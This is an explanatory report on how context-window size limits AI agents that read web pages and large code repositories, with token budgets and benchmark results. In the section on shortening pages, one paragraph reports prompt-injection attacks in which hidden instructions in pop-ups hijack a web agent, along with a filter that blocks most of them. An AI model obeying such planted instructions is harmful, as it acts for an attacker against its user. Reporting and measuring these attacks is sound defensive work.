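For Llama 3.1, the shift is about 42,000 tokens and the constant is 128. A token 50,000 places back is therefore treated as about 8,100 places back. Another token is actually at that distance, so the model has to tell the two apart by their content.

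STRING raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the four-number test from 66.0% to 95.2%. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, it raised Llama 3.1 70B from 66.6% to 81.7% and Qwen2 72B from 53.7% to 84.6%. The text and each model's weights were the same with and without STRING, so neither the content nor a lack of stored knowledge can explain the gains. The gains varied more on InfiniteBench, a more diverse set of long tasks. Llama 3.1 70B's average rose by nearly 12 points there, but most of that came from one lookup task, and the other eight rose by about 4 points on average.

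Rare distances can't explain every failure. In the length study, models lost accuracy even when the facts were right beside the question. An and colleagues found that most failures occurred in the first third of the document, which is farthest from the question, but in Liu and colleagues' tests GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the answer at the start. Scale probably explains the difference. Liu and colleagues used inputs of a few thousand tokens, a range well represented in training, while many of the failures at the start came from models with windows of 32,000 tokens or more. An and colleagues could not examine commercial models' training data, and their own training runs stopped at 4,096 tokens.

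Training may also help create the U-shaped curve. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same short title, found that training on tasks that require early information makes a model favour the start, training on tasks that require recent information makes it favour the end, and training on a mixture produces the U. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found a U-shape in how strongly each token influences the output of untrained models. Early tokens can influence every token after them, and the last token has a direct path to the output. The two findings are compatible if the design gives a model its initial preference and the training data then strengthens or weakens it. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) trained Vicuna-7B, an older open model, on passages whose order gave no clue to where the answer was. This improved accuracy in the middle without reducing it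 at the start.

Training on longer texts may help with rare distances, but it can also weaken a model's language understanding and general knowledge. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the length of the pieces from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on both abilities peaked at around 2,048 tokens and then declined. They attribute the decline to models storing less knowledge in their weights when they can rely on more relevant text in the input. The largest of these models had 750 million parameters, so the best length for a leading commercial model could be very different.

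## A large web page: how many pages an agent could read

With the context windows of 2024, an agent could read from zero to about 300 web pages before it ran out of room. The number depended on the size of the window and on the form in which the harness gave the page to the model. The same page can take about 2,000 tokens in one form and 140,000 in another.

### The forms a page can take

A browser stores a page as a tree of elements such as headings, links, buttons and table cells. HTML is this tree written out as text. Raw HTML keeps nearly everything, including hidden elements and attributes, which are settings attached to an element, such as a link's address. Much of this is useful only to the browser. Raw HTML also leaves out some things a person would see, such as content embedded from other websites and graphics that a program draws directly on the page (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025,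 *Beyond Pixels*).

Cleaned HTML is what remains after a program deletes scripts, styling and empty or invisible elements. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Their cleaning reduced the average page from 1,135 elements to 580, but removed the element the agent needed for its next action about 5% of the time.

An accessibility tree is shorter still. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used one that gives each element's number, role, text and properties. To press the button "[1582] Add to Cart", the agent writes "click [1582]". The tree keeps much of the page's structure but loses its appearance and most of its layout.

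Accessibility trees also differ in how much detail they include. In an example from *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), the longer of two trees for a shop's admin page marks the "All Store Views" button as opening a menu. The shorter tree omits this, so the agent has to click the button to find out.

Plain text keeps the words but loses most of the structure, so the harness has to add the links and buttons back. A screenshot shows layout and charts, and according to *WebCanvas* (2024), it can include controls that the accessibility tree misses. But the model has to output the exact location to click, so many harnesses draw numbered boxes around the controls and add a text list of them.

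Schiepanski and Piël compared these forms on 52 pages from 18 tasks. They asked GPT-4o which elements to use next and estimated text token counts from file size.

| Form of the page | Average tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 139,780 | 42% |
| Shortened HTML | 21,130 | 73% |
| Plain text with controls left in HTML | 5,240 | 46% |
| Screenshot | 2,290 | 2% |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes and text list | 3,780 | 67% |
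| The text list alone | 1,460 | 62% |

The result for raw HTML is mostly due to the size of the context window. About 22 of the 52 pages were too long for GPT-4o, and it was right on 22 of the remaining 30, or 73%, the same rate as with shortened HTML. Those 30 pages may have been easier, though. The image added little to the text list, and the 6-point difference could be chance. Comparing the list with the HTML forms isn't entirely fair, because the model could identify elements in the list by number but had to write a more complicated expression for those in HTML.

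### How long the pages are

The longest pages in these studies come from WorkArena, a set of 33 kinds of office task on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for things like IT requests. Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) report in *WorkArena* that the pages ran from 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML even after basic cleaning. They called this "prohibitively large" and gave their agents accessibility trees instead.

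In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) later measured both forms on WorkArena. Input to the model, including instructions, averaged 56,653 tokens per call with HTML and 6,720 with accessibility trees. Keeping the four previous trees in the prompt raised the accessibility-tree average to 26,184, an increase of about 4,900 tokens for each old page.

WebArena's pages are shorter. It has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's admin system. In *FocusAgent*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) grouped WebArena's accessibility trees by length. By far the largest group averaged 2,170 tokens, and the group with the longest trees about 9,800. Deng and colleagues measured Mind2Web's pages in elements rather than tokens, so their figures can't be compared directly.

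### A budget for reading pages

The formula from the first section gives the number of calls that fit in a window. This example assumes:

- 5,000 tokens of fixed text (instructions, tool definitions and the task)
- 6,500 tokens added per step, of which 6,000 are a page's accessibility tree and 500 are the model's reasoning and action
- an output reserve of 4,096 tokens, or 8,192 for Gemini
- a harness that keeps every page in the history

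For a 128,000-token window such as GPT-4 Turbo's:

n ≤ 1 + (128,000 − 5,000 − 4,096)/6,500 = 19.3

So 19 calls fit. The agent makes the first call before it has opened anything, so it can read 18 pages. The next table repeats the calculation for other windows and for two kinds of HTML page, again allowing 500 tokens per step for the model's output. The row for 1 million tokens, a common size in 2026, uses the larger reserve.

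| Context window | Accessibility trees | Average raw HTML page (139,780 tokens) | Longest WorkArena page (500,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 19 calls | 1 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 million | 152 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 million | 306 | 15 | 4 |

A result of 1 means the agent can ask to open the page but can't read it. The average raw page in Schiepanski and Piël's sample is larger than GPT-4 Turbo's whole window, so the second call would fail. Another table in their paper gives an average of 111,740 tokens, which would just fit. Either way, 42% of their pages were over 128,000 tokens.

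The number of accessibility-tree calls that fit depends heavily on the assumed page size. A window of 128,000 tokens fits 45 calls with WebArena's typical tree of 2,170 tokens, but only 12 with its longest trees. To stay within 64,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo's effective context length on RULER, an agent would have to stop after 10 calls of the assumed size.

Cost limits the agent too. By the first section's formula for total input, the 19 calls process

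19 × 5,000 + 6,500 × (19 × 18)/2 = 1,206,500 tokens

At GPT-4 Turbo's price of $10 per million input tokens, that is about $12 for one task, not counting output. With only the current page in the prompt, the same 19 calls would take about 212,000 tokens and cost $2.12. Filling Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2-million-token window would take 306 calls and 305 million input tokens. Without caching, that would have cost about $2,100 at the May 2024 price, so most tasks would have exceeded their budget long before they filled the window.

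### How agents coped in 2024

Agent builders had four main ways to fit pages into the window, and each could remove something the agent needed.

Deng and colleagues had a small model rank the page's elements before a large model saw them. The small model, DeBERTa, has only 86 million parameters, so it can score every element on the page cheaply. The method has four steps:

1. The harness combines the task and the agent's previous actions into a query.
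2. It describes each element by its tag, text, main attributes, parent and children, and the small model scores how well the element matches the query.
3. The harness keeps the 50 best elements and their neighbours.
4. The large model receives the candidates in groups of five, with "none of these" as a sixth option. The winners go into new groups until one is left.

The 50 candidates included the right element 88.9% of the time for new tasks on websites from the training data, and 85.3% of the time on unfamiliar websites. The average task takes 7.3 actions, so if misses are independent, even a large model that always chose correctly from the candidates could complete only about 42% of tasks on familiar sites and 31% on unfamiliar ones. The best model trained in the study completed about 5% of tasks on each, getting 52.0% of individual steps right on familiar sites and 38.9% on unfamiliar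 ones. GPT-4 completed 2% of tasks in a smaller test with only ten candidates.

Models still made many mistakes when given the whole page. In *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), Google's PaLM 2-L got about a fifth of Mind2Web's steps right with raw HTML, and did better with a method that summarised the page and looked up the parts it needed. *What's important here?* (2023) also found lower accuracy on the longest Mind2Web pages, though its sample included few of them.

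A ranker tends to fail when the control the agent needs next has little to do with the wording of the task. For instance, the first step in filtering a list may be to open an unlabelled menu. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes a WorkArena case in which search-based filters removed a control the agent needed because the control's text shared no word with the goal.

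The second method, truncation, is simpler. Drouin and colleagues limited GPT-4o's prompts to 40,000 tokens, less than a third of its window, and cut longer pages from the end. The limit was 15,000 for GPT-3.5 and 8,000 for Llama 3. Cutting a long form this way can remove the Submit button, so the agent can fill in the form but not send it. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) similarly objects that cutting at a character count may remove essential controls while keeping repetitive content.

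When Kerboua and colleagues limited GPT-4.1's prompts to 5,000 tokens by cutting off the bottom of pages, its success rate fell from 53.6% to 44.5% on WorkArena and from 36.5% to 29.1% on WebArena.

Some harnesses cut more selectively. The one in *Environment Maps* (2026) keeps the first ten items in a run of similar elements, shortens long text and then limits the result to 20,000 characters. Half of its WebArena observations were 4,281 characters or less, roughly 1,100 tokens. But an agent looking for the cheapest of 40 products in one list might see only the first ten, and could give a wrong answer without any sign of an error.

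Paging gives the agent one screen at a time and lets it scroll. WebArena offered this option for models with small windows. Every scroll uses a step, and Drouin and colleagues allowed only 15 per task. An agent that has to compare the first and last rows of a table ten screens long would spend nine of its 15 steps scrolling. When Drouin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 only the visible elements, its success rate on WorkArena fell from 8.5% to 5.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

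The last method was to drop old observations. WebArena's baseline agents received only the current page and the previous action, and *AutoGuide* (2024) did the same because each observation was long. This removes the limit on the number of calls, but the agent loses what it read. One WebArena task is to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on a map, and write a route into a file. By the time the agent reaches the map, its prompt no longer contains the Wikipedia page with the museums' names.

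Enomoto and colleagues found that keeping the four previous pages raised GPT-5.1's success rate on WorkArena from 55.8% to 58.8%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash with little reasoning from 28.5% to 39.4%. For GPT-5.1, keeping only the changes between pages over the last nine steps worked as well as keeping all nine pages, and used 13,670 tokens per call instead of 39,011.

More memory didn't always help. Drouin and colleagues found that agents that could see their earlier reasoning tended to stick to early mistakes. Dropping old pages is still common. For example, the text harness in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) allows only 26,000 input tokens and replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts when the conversation exceeds that limit.

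These agents had limits other than the context window. GPT-4's best score on WebArena was 14.41%, compared with 78.24% for people. When instructed to stop if a task was impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done.

### Shortening pages in 2025 and 2026

FocusAgent also uses a small model to filter the page, but this one is a language model that reads the whole accessibility tree. The harness numbers the tree's lines, the small model returns the ranges worth keeping, and a note in each gap gives the number of lines removed. The small model's prompt tells it to keep a line if in doubt. The standard errors in these results are between 2 and 3 points.

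| Model choosing the actions | Page it received | WorkArena | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Full tree | 53.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Filtered by GPT-4.1 mini | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Filtered by GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full tree | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Filtered by GPT-4.1 mini | 52.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Full tree | 27.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Filtered by GPT-5 mini | 38.2% | 21.8% |

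The filters removed 50% to 63% of the tokens. With GPT-5 mini as the filter, GPT-4.1 did about as well as with full trees, and the cost of the 330 WorkArena tasks fell from $55.60 to $38.10. But an ordinary keyword search that kept the best-matching pieces of 400 tokens scored 53.3% and cost $34.30. Its score depended heavily on the size of the pieces, and fell to 45.8% with 200-token pieces. The language-model filter was also slow. GPT-4.1 mini added 7.6 seconds to each step, which took 2.5 seconds without it.

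The agent could fail when the filter removed even a small part of a page. In a task to order an iPad mini, the filter kept the product listing but removed the "Preview" button that opens the colour and storage options. The agent scrolled up and down looking for them, and 11 of its 15 actions were repeats. In four chart-reading tasks, Claude could answer in one step from the full tree. The filter removed the chart's values, which were in image descriptions, and Claude spent all 15 steps looking for them on other pages.

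Enomoto and colleagues tested this more systematically by taking steps from successful runs and searching for the smallest set of page elements whose removal made the agent fail. On WorkArena, these sets averaged fewer than two elements, and 80% had just one. A filter can therefore keep nearly all of a 100,000-token page and still make the agent fail.

They then used these sets to compare 11 ways of presenting or shortening HTML. The content a filter should keep depended on the website. Removing all text would have lost an essential element in 59.5% of cases on WebLinx, a collection of recorded browsing sessions, but in only 30.5% on WorkArena, where attributes mattered more. Filters that used a large language model kept more of the essential elements but were slow. Their version of FocusAgent, which used a much larger model than the original and read HTML, took 106 seconds per WorkArena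 page, while an agent reading the full page took 66 seconds for the entire step.

The best compromise was a short program that another language model had tuned for each website collection. It cut pages to about a fifth of their length. On WorkArena it reduced the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds, but the agent kept only 84% of its original success rate.

Schiepanski and Piël shorten HTML with a program that needs no training on a particular site. It merges nested elements while keeping buttons and links, drops attributes that a language model had rated as unimportant, and removes the least central sentences from long text. All 52 shortened pages fit in GPT-4o's window, taking up 16.5% of it on average. At that size, six calls fit in the budget example's 128,000 tokens. Merging elements did no measurable harm, but stripping nearly all the HTML structure lowered accuracy from 73% to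 between 42% and 46%.

Filtering also has a security benefit. Web pages can contain hidden instructions written by an attacker, which an agent may follow as if they came from its user. Kerboua and colleagues tested such attacks in pop-ups, and 90.4% succeeded against GPT-4.1. A filter with a warning in its prompt cut that to 1.0%, but the agent still completed only 2% of its tasks because the filter had also removed the button that closed the pop-up.

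### Whether fuller pages help

In 2026 experiments, Enomoto and colleagues gave 330 WorkArena tasks to a range of models, once with accessibility trees and once with HTML that included layout information. The strongest models did better with the fuller HTML pages.

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 49.1% | 57.9% |
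| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, more reasoning | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 39.7% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% |

FocusAgent's results are consistent with this, since shorter pages helped Qwen3-235B on WorkArena but probably hurt Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain from HTML also grew when GPT-5.1 used more reasoning.

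Most of the improvement came from a few kinds of task. With HTML, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 39 more of the 60 list-filtering tasks, which accounts for most of its overall gain. In 2024, Drouin and colleagues' agents completed none of these tasks using accessibility trees. Those failures may have been due partly to missing information, not just to weak models. GPT-5.1 also did better at sorting lists and reading charts, but slightly worse at filling in forms.

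HTML may have helped because it showed which elements lay on top of others. Agents using it made fewer clicks that another element blocked. The weaker gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use elements that did not exist. Differences in text format explain only part of the gain. When both forms used the same tagged format, GPT-5.1 still scored 13.3 points higher with HTML, but Gemini's gain from HTML shrank to 2.7 points when both used indented text.

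The study's tasks are all on one company's platform, and it predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the pattern holds, these newer models should also benefit from fuller pages, at least on sites where layout matters. But HTML took more than eight times as many tokens per call as accessibility trees. An agent that kept every HTML page in context would fill a 1-million-token window in 18 calls, about as many as a 128,000-token window allowed with accessibility trees in 2024.

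## A code repository: reading a codebase larger than the window

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could fix real problems in 12 Python projects. The projects average about 438,000 lines of code outside the tests, or between 3.6 and 14.6 million tokens. The largest context window of 2024 was 2 million tokens, so an agent had to choose what to read. Agents that searched the code and read it in short pieces solved several times as many problems as models that received a batch of likely files in one prompt.

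### How many tokens a repository takes

When Google launched Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, it equated 1 million tokens with 30,000 lines of code, according to Techopedia's *Google's Next-Gen LLM Gemini 1.5 Takes the Token Race to ChatGPT*. In 2025 Anthropic equated the same number of tokens with over 75,000 lines. At those rates, 438,000 lines would take about 14.6 million and 5.8 million tokens, respectively. The table adds a third published rate and two measured ones.

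| Source of the rate | Lines per million tokens | Tokens per line | Average SWE-bench repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, at launch | 30,000 | 33 | 14.6 million tokens |
| Google, developer documentation | 50,000 | 20 | 8.8 million |
| Anthropic | 75,000 | 13 | 5.8 million |
| A prompt from SWE-bench | 75,000 | 13 | 5.9 million |
| A codebase from a Google demonstration | 123,000 | 8 | 3.6 million |

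The published rates probably differ mainly because they are based on different line lengths. Google's *Long context* bases its 50,000 lines on "the standard 80 characters per line", or four characters per token. But 80 characters is a common maximum for a line of code, and many lines are much shorter or empty. In one Python file discussed below, the first 100 lines average about 30 characters. At four characters per token, the launch figure would require lines of about 130 characters. Both companies may also have rounded down to be safe. 9to5Google's *Gemini 1.5 Pro now offers a 2M token context window for devs* (2024) puts the capacity of the 2-million-token window at "60,000+ lines".

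The measured rates are better evidence. Google's *Problem solving across 100,633 lines of code* (2024) puts its demonstration file at 816,511 tokens, or about 8 per line. The file has more than three times as many lines as the launch figure would allow. The SWE-bench prompt had 1,558 lines and 20,882 tokens, including the problem description and instructions. Jimenez and colleagues found that Llama's tokenizer produces 42% more tokens than GPT-4's from the same text. If they counted this prompt with Llama's tokenizer, GPT-4 would have needed only about nine tokens per line.

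Even at 8 tokens per line, the average repository is nearly twice the size of Gemini 1.5 Pro's window. The smallest of the 12, a library called requests, has about 30,000 lines, or 243,000 tokens, which was too much for any OpenAI or Anthropic model of 2024. Gemini could have held six of the repositories, but those six supply only 363 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. The windows of about 1 million tokens common in December 2026 would hold five of the repositories.

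### Choosing files by keyword

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from about 93,000 pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project. They kept the roughly 11,400 that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

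For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and some or all of the code as it was before the fix. It has to write a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes the tests that the real fix repaired and doesn't break any that already passed. The real fixes changed an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files, so the model needs only a tiny part of the repository, but that part has to be found first.

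The researchers used BM25, a standard keyword search, to find relevant files. It ranks files by the words they share with the issue and gives rare words more weight. The harness added the best-ranked files to the prompt until it reached a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens. For comparison, in what the researchers called the "oracle" setting, the model received exactly the files that the real fix had edited, labelled "the right files" in the table. SWE-Llama is an open model that the researchers trained for this task.

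| | 13,000 tokens | 27,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | Only the right files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the right files found | 29.6% | 44.4% | 51.1% | – |
| Tasks with every right file found | 26.1% | 39.8% | 45.9% | – |
| Issues solved by Claude 2 | 1.96% | 1.87% | 1.22% | 4.80% |
| Issues solved by SWE-Llama 13B | 0.70% | 0.48% | 0.00% | 3.97% |

With longer prompts, the search found more of the right files, but Claude 2 solved fewer issues. It solved about 45 with the shortest prompts, 43 with the middle length and 28 with the longest. The drop from 45 to 43 could easily be chance, but the drop to 28 is harder to dismiss, because a longer prompt should contain nearly everything the shorter one did. With the longest prompts, Claude 2 must have failed on at least 17 issues that it had solved with the shortest.

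The added files were especially confusing distractors because the search had picked them for sharing words with the issue. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that models often could not locate the code that needed changing. When they cut the right files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, Claude 2's score rose from 4.8% to 5.9%. However, this also revealed roughly where the change belonged, so some of the gain may have come from that hint and not from the shorter text.

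SWE-Llama's fall to zero is weaker evidence about the effect of context length. Its training prompts had contained only files that needed editing, so it had learned to edit every file in its prompt.

Choosing the right files would not have been enough to solve most issues. Claude 2 failed on 94% of them even when the prompt showed it where to make the change. The right files alone could also be too long for the context window. They fit in GPT-4's window, then 32,768 tokens, for 84% of tasks, and in Claude 2's 100,000 tokens for 96%.

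### Searching and reading in pieces

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) lets the model look for the code itself, using a harness that provides a command line and a few extra commands. The model can search for a file name, or for a word in one file or a whole folder. If a search finds more than 50 results, the harness returns none of them and prompts the model to narrow the search. Opening a file shows 100 lines at a time, and the model can scroll or jump to a line number. The edit command replaces a range of lines and rejects changes that introduce a syntax error.

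The harness also shortens the history. It keeps the last five observations in full and replaces each older one with a line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)", but it leaves the model's reasoning and commands in place.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench's issues (286 of 2,294), compared with 1.3% when the same model was given files chosen by keyword search in a single prompt. Claude 3 Opus improved from 3.8% to 10.5%. But each issue SWE-agent solved with GPT-4 Turbo cost $1.59 on average, compared with $0.13 for the single prompt.

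Reading in pieces explains only part of this improvement, because the agent could also run code and correct its mistakes. Yang and colleagues separated some of these effects on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler issues. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of them from a single prompt, 11.0% as an agent with an ordinary command line, and 18.0% with SWE-agent's commands. They then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time.

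| Version of SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All observations kept in full | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows results one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

Showing the agent whole files did more harm than showing it too little. One file in the paper's examples has 3,093 lines, which is 25,000 to 41,000 tokens at the measured rates, so three to five files of that size would fill GPT-4 Turbo's window. Even with one such file, the agent would be looking for a few lines among thousands. Searching one result at a time also failed, because the agent tended to step through every match and could use up its budget or its context window.

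Keeping the full history lowered the score by 3 points, or nine issues. Old observations take up room, and after an edit they show an outdated version of the file. The evidence for this effect is consistent but modest. Six runs of the standard version scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the 3-point gap is larger than the usual variation between runs. On a separate set of 37 issues, GPT-4 Turbo did better with the shortened history in all four comparisons, by 1 to 2 points, and Claude 3 Opus did better in three of four. Doubling the viewer to 200 lines also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score in all four comparisons on that set, but the results for Claude were mixed.

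A harness designer today would also have to weigh the gain from a shorter history against the cost of breaking the prompt cache.

SWE-agent used little of the available window. Its successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo averaged 14.7 calls and $1.59. Even if all of that money had been spent on input at $10 per million tokens, each call would have averaged about 11,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the window. A larger window would have done little to prevent most of the failures. Yang and colleagues stopped each run at $4, which typically allowed 30 to 40 calls. When they had GPT-4o classify the failures on SWE-bench Lite, about half were fixes that were wrong or too narrow, and another 23% involved a series of failed edits. The remaining quarter included cases in which the agent never found the right file.

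### One issue from start to finish

One of the issues SWE-agent solved comes from requests, a library that programs use to fetch web pages. A user reported that it turned the command b'GET', where the b marks a sequence of bytes, into the text "b'GET'", with the b and the quotation marks included. Web servers didn't recognise that command and returned an error. The user named the file, sessions.py, and quoted the faulty line.

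Yang and colleagues print the complete run with GPT-4 Turbo. The token counts below are estimates at four characters per token.

| Call | What the agent did | What it got back | Tokens returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for files named sessions.py | Two paths | 60 |
| 2 | Opened the likelier one | Lines 1–100 of 671 | 900 |
| 3 | Searched it for "builtin_str" | Matches on lines 16 and 428 | 90 |
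| 4 | Jumped to line 428 | Lines 413–512 | 1,000 |
| 5 | Replaced line 428 with four lines | Lines 378–477 of the new version | 1,200 |
| 6 | Created a test script | An empty file | 40 |
| 7 | Wrote the script | The 16-line script | 200 |
| 8 | Ran it | A message that the request had worked | 40 |
| 9 | Deleted it | A confirmation | 40 |
| 10 | Submitted the patch | – | – |

The observations come to about 3,600 tokens, and the agent's reasoning and commands add about 1,200. The instructions, command descriptions and issue take about 2,300 more. The harness also adds a worked example of a different issue to every run. The agent saw 235 different lines of the original code, less than 1% of the repository. Putting the entire requests repository into the prompt would have taken at least 243,000 tokens.

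By the tenth call, the harness had replaced the first four observations with one-line notes, which removed about 2,000 tokens. That hardly matters in such a short run, but in a run of 30 calls, most with a 100-line view, the same method would remove more than 20,000 tokens from each of the last few prompts.

The patch passed the project's tests, but a maintainer would have chosen a different fix. The library already had a function, to_native_string, that did the same conversion, and the real fix used it. The function's name was on line 21, in the first view the agent opened, but its code was in another file. The agent never read that file and wrote its own version of the conversion. An agent that reads only what it searches for can easily duplicate code this way.

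This issue was also unusually easy to find, because the report included the file's name and an exact phrase to search for. If a user had only described web requests failing, the agent would have had to guess search terms and would probably have read much more.

### Putting the code directly into the window

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative of giving the model a large amount of code at once. It has two parts, both with inputs from 32,000 to 1 million tokens.

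The repair part has 600 tasks in the style of SWE-bench, 100 at each length. Unlike in the keyword experiment, every prompt contains all the code the model needs, and random files from the same repository fill the rest. The model has to find the relevant code among about eight files at 32,000 tokens and about 200 at 1 million. It writes one patch and can't run anything.

| Issues solved | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
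|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 6% | 5% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% | 6% | 7% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Rando and colleagues emphasise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 29% to 3%, but the 3% figure is doubtful. They list the model's window as 256,000 tokens, while Anthropic's published limit was 200,000, so some of the prompts behind that figure may not have fit. The drop to 15% at 128,000 tokens is safer evidence and still a loss of about half.

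A year later, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score held steady up to 256,000 tokens, a length at which its predecessor solved almost nothing. Its score then halved at 512,000 tokens and fell further at 1 million. With only 100 issues at each length, differences of a few points mean little, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores show no clear trend.

Length can't explain GPT-4.1's low scores, because the model did just as badly on the shortest prompts. Rando and colleagues write that it solved nothing, though their table gives 1% to 2%. They suggest that newer models are becoming more specialised, but a model that often wrote patches in the wrong format would produce the same scores.

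The other part of the benchmark has 443 multiple-choice questions about how a repository works, such as why a function behaves in an unexpected way. Here the prompt contains the whole repository, with the files in alphabetical order. GPT-4 turned real GitHub discussions into questions, and the researchers removed any that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code.

Most models did about as well on large repositories as on small ones. GPT-4.1 answered 72.6% of questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 80.0% at 1 million, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.3% and 66.0%. Guessing would score 25%. The clearest failure was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, which dropped from 70.2% at 512,000 tokens to 40.0% at 1 million. There are only 47 to 113 questions at each length, so differences of less than about ten points could be due to chance. GPT-4 couldn't answer the questions from memory, but newer models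 may have learned about some of these public projects in training.

The two parts probably differ because a question can often be answered from one or two passages, and the four options narrow the search. A patch has to be right in every detail, because a single failed test counts as complete failure. Agent builders therefore have more reason to use a long prompt for explaining an unfamiliar codebase than for repairing it, provided the codebase fits.

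A full window was also expensive. A 1-million-token prompt to Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $7 at the May 2024 price, more than four times SWE-agent's average cost per solved issue. Gemini solved no more than 6% of repair tasks at any prompt length, even though every prompt contained the right files. The two tests used different issues, so this rate can't be compared directly with SWE-agent's.

All of these models are at least a year and a half old, so LongCodeBench's scores are a poor guide to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) returns to the multiple-choice questions, but it identifies the models it compares only as GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The closest results for more recent models are the graph-search scores in the 2026 model cards. Other researchers have instead run agents under small context limits on SWE-bench Verified,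 a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench.

*LoCoBench* (2025) argues that long-context benchmarks for code mostly cover understanding and completing code, and neglect complex work across many files. LongCodeBench's repair tasks partly fill this gap, but they allow only one attempt. A programmer who could see the whole codebase would also run the tests, see what broke and try again. An agent with a window of 1 million tokens can do the same, so a benchmark that withholds the tests underestimates how much the long window helps the agent.

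## Whether agents need long contexts: the 2026 experiments

The leading models of December 2026 accept about 1 million tokens, but a harness can keep each call far shorter by compacting the history and leaving long documents on disk for the agent to search. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested two strong models this way on 13 benchmarks. With limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens per call, the models usually did about as well as they did with the full history or the whole document in the prompt. The evidence is good for coding agents that work alone but weaker for questions about long documents. None of the benchmarks was built to make a model judge every line of a text.

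### The case for reading everything

An agent that searches a document can choose the wrong search terms and miss the passage it needs. The coding agent that fixed the requests library, for example, never opened the file with a function it could have reused. A model with the whole text in its prompt doesn't depend on a search to find a passage, though it may still overlook it. Some tasks also seem to need information from the entire text.

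Google's example was Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and a single grammar manual. In *What is a long context window?*, Gartenberg (2024) quotes Machel Reid of Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 1.5 Pro could not translate into Kalamang when simply asked to. With the whole manual and some example sentences in its prompt, it learned to translate from English about as well as a person using the same material. Translating even a short sentence may require vocabulary from one chapter of the manual and word order from another.

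Belcak and colleagues also gave the agent a Kalamang translation question, with a grammar of about 1 million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens, stored as a file. The agent searched for a word from the sentence, read 36 lines around a match, and then looked up more grammar and examples. They present the run only as an illustration and don't report the agent's answer, so the run can't show whether a few passages work as well as the whole grammar.

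### Compaction on coding tasks

The main tests used Claude Opus 4.5, which has a window of 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which has 1.05 million. The harness lets the model run one command at a time. In the standard version, it keeps every command and result in the prompt. In the compacting version, it has a total limit and a lower threshold. With a limit of 24,000 tokens and a threshold of 18,000, it works as follows:

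1. The agent works normally until the conversation passes 18,000 tokens.
2. The harness tells the model to stop and write a handoff note. The other 6,000 tokens leave room for this.
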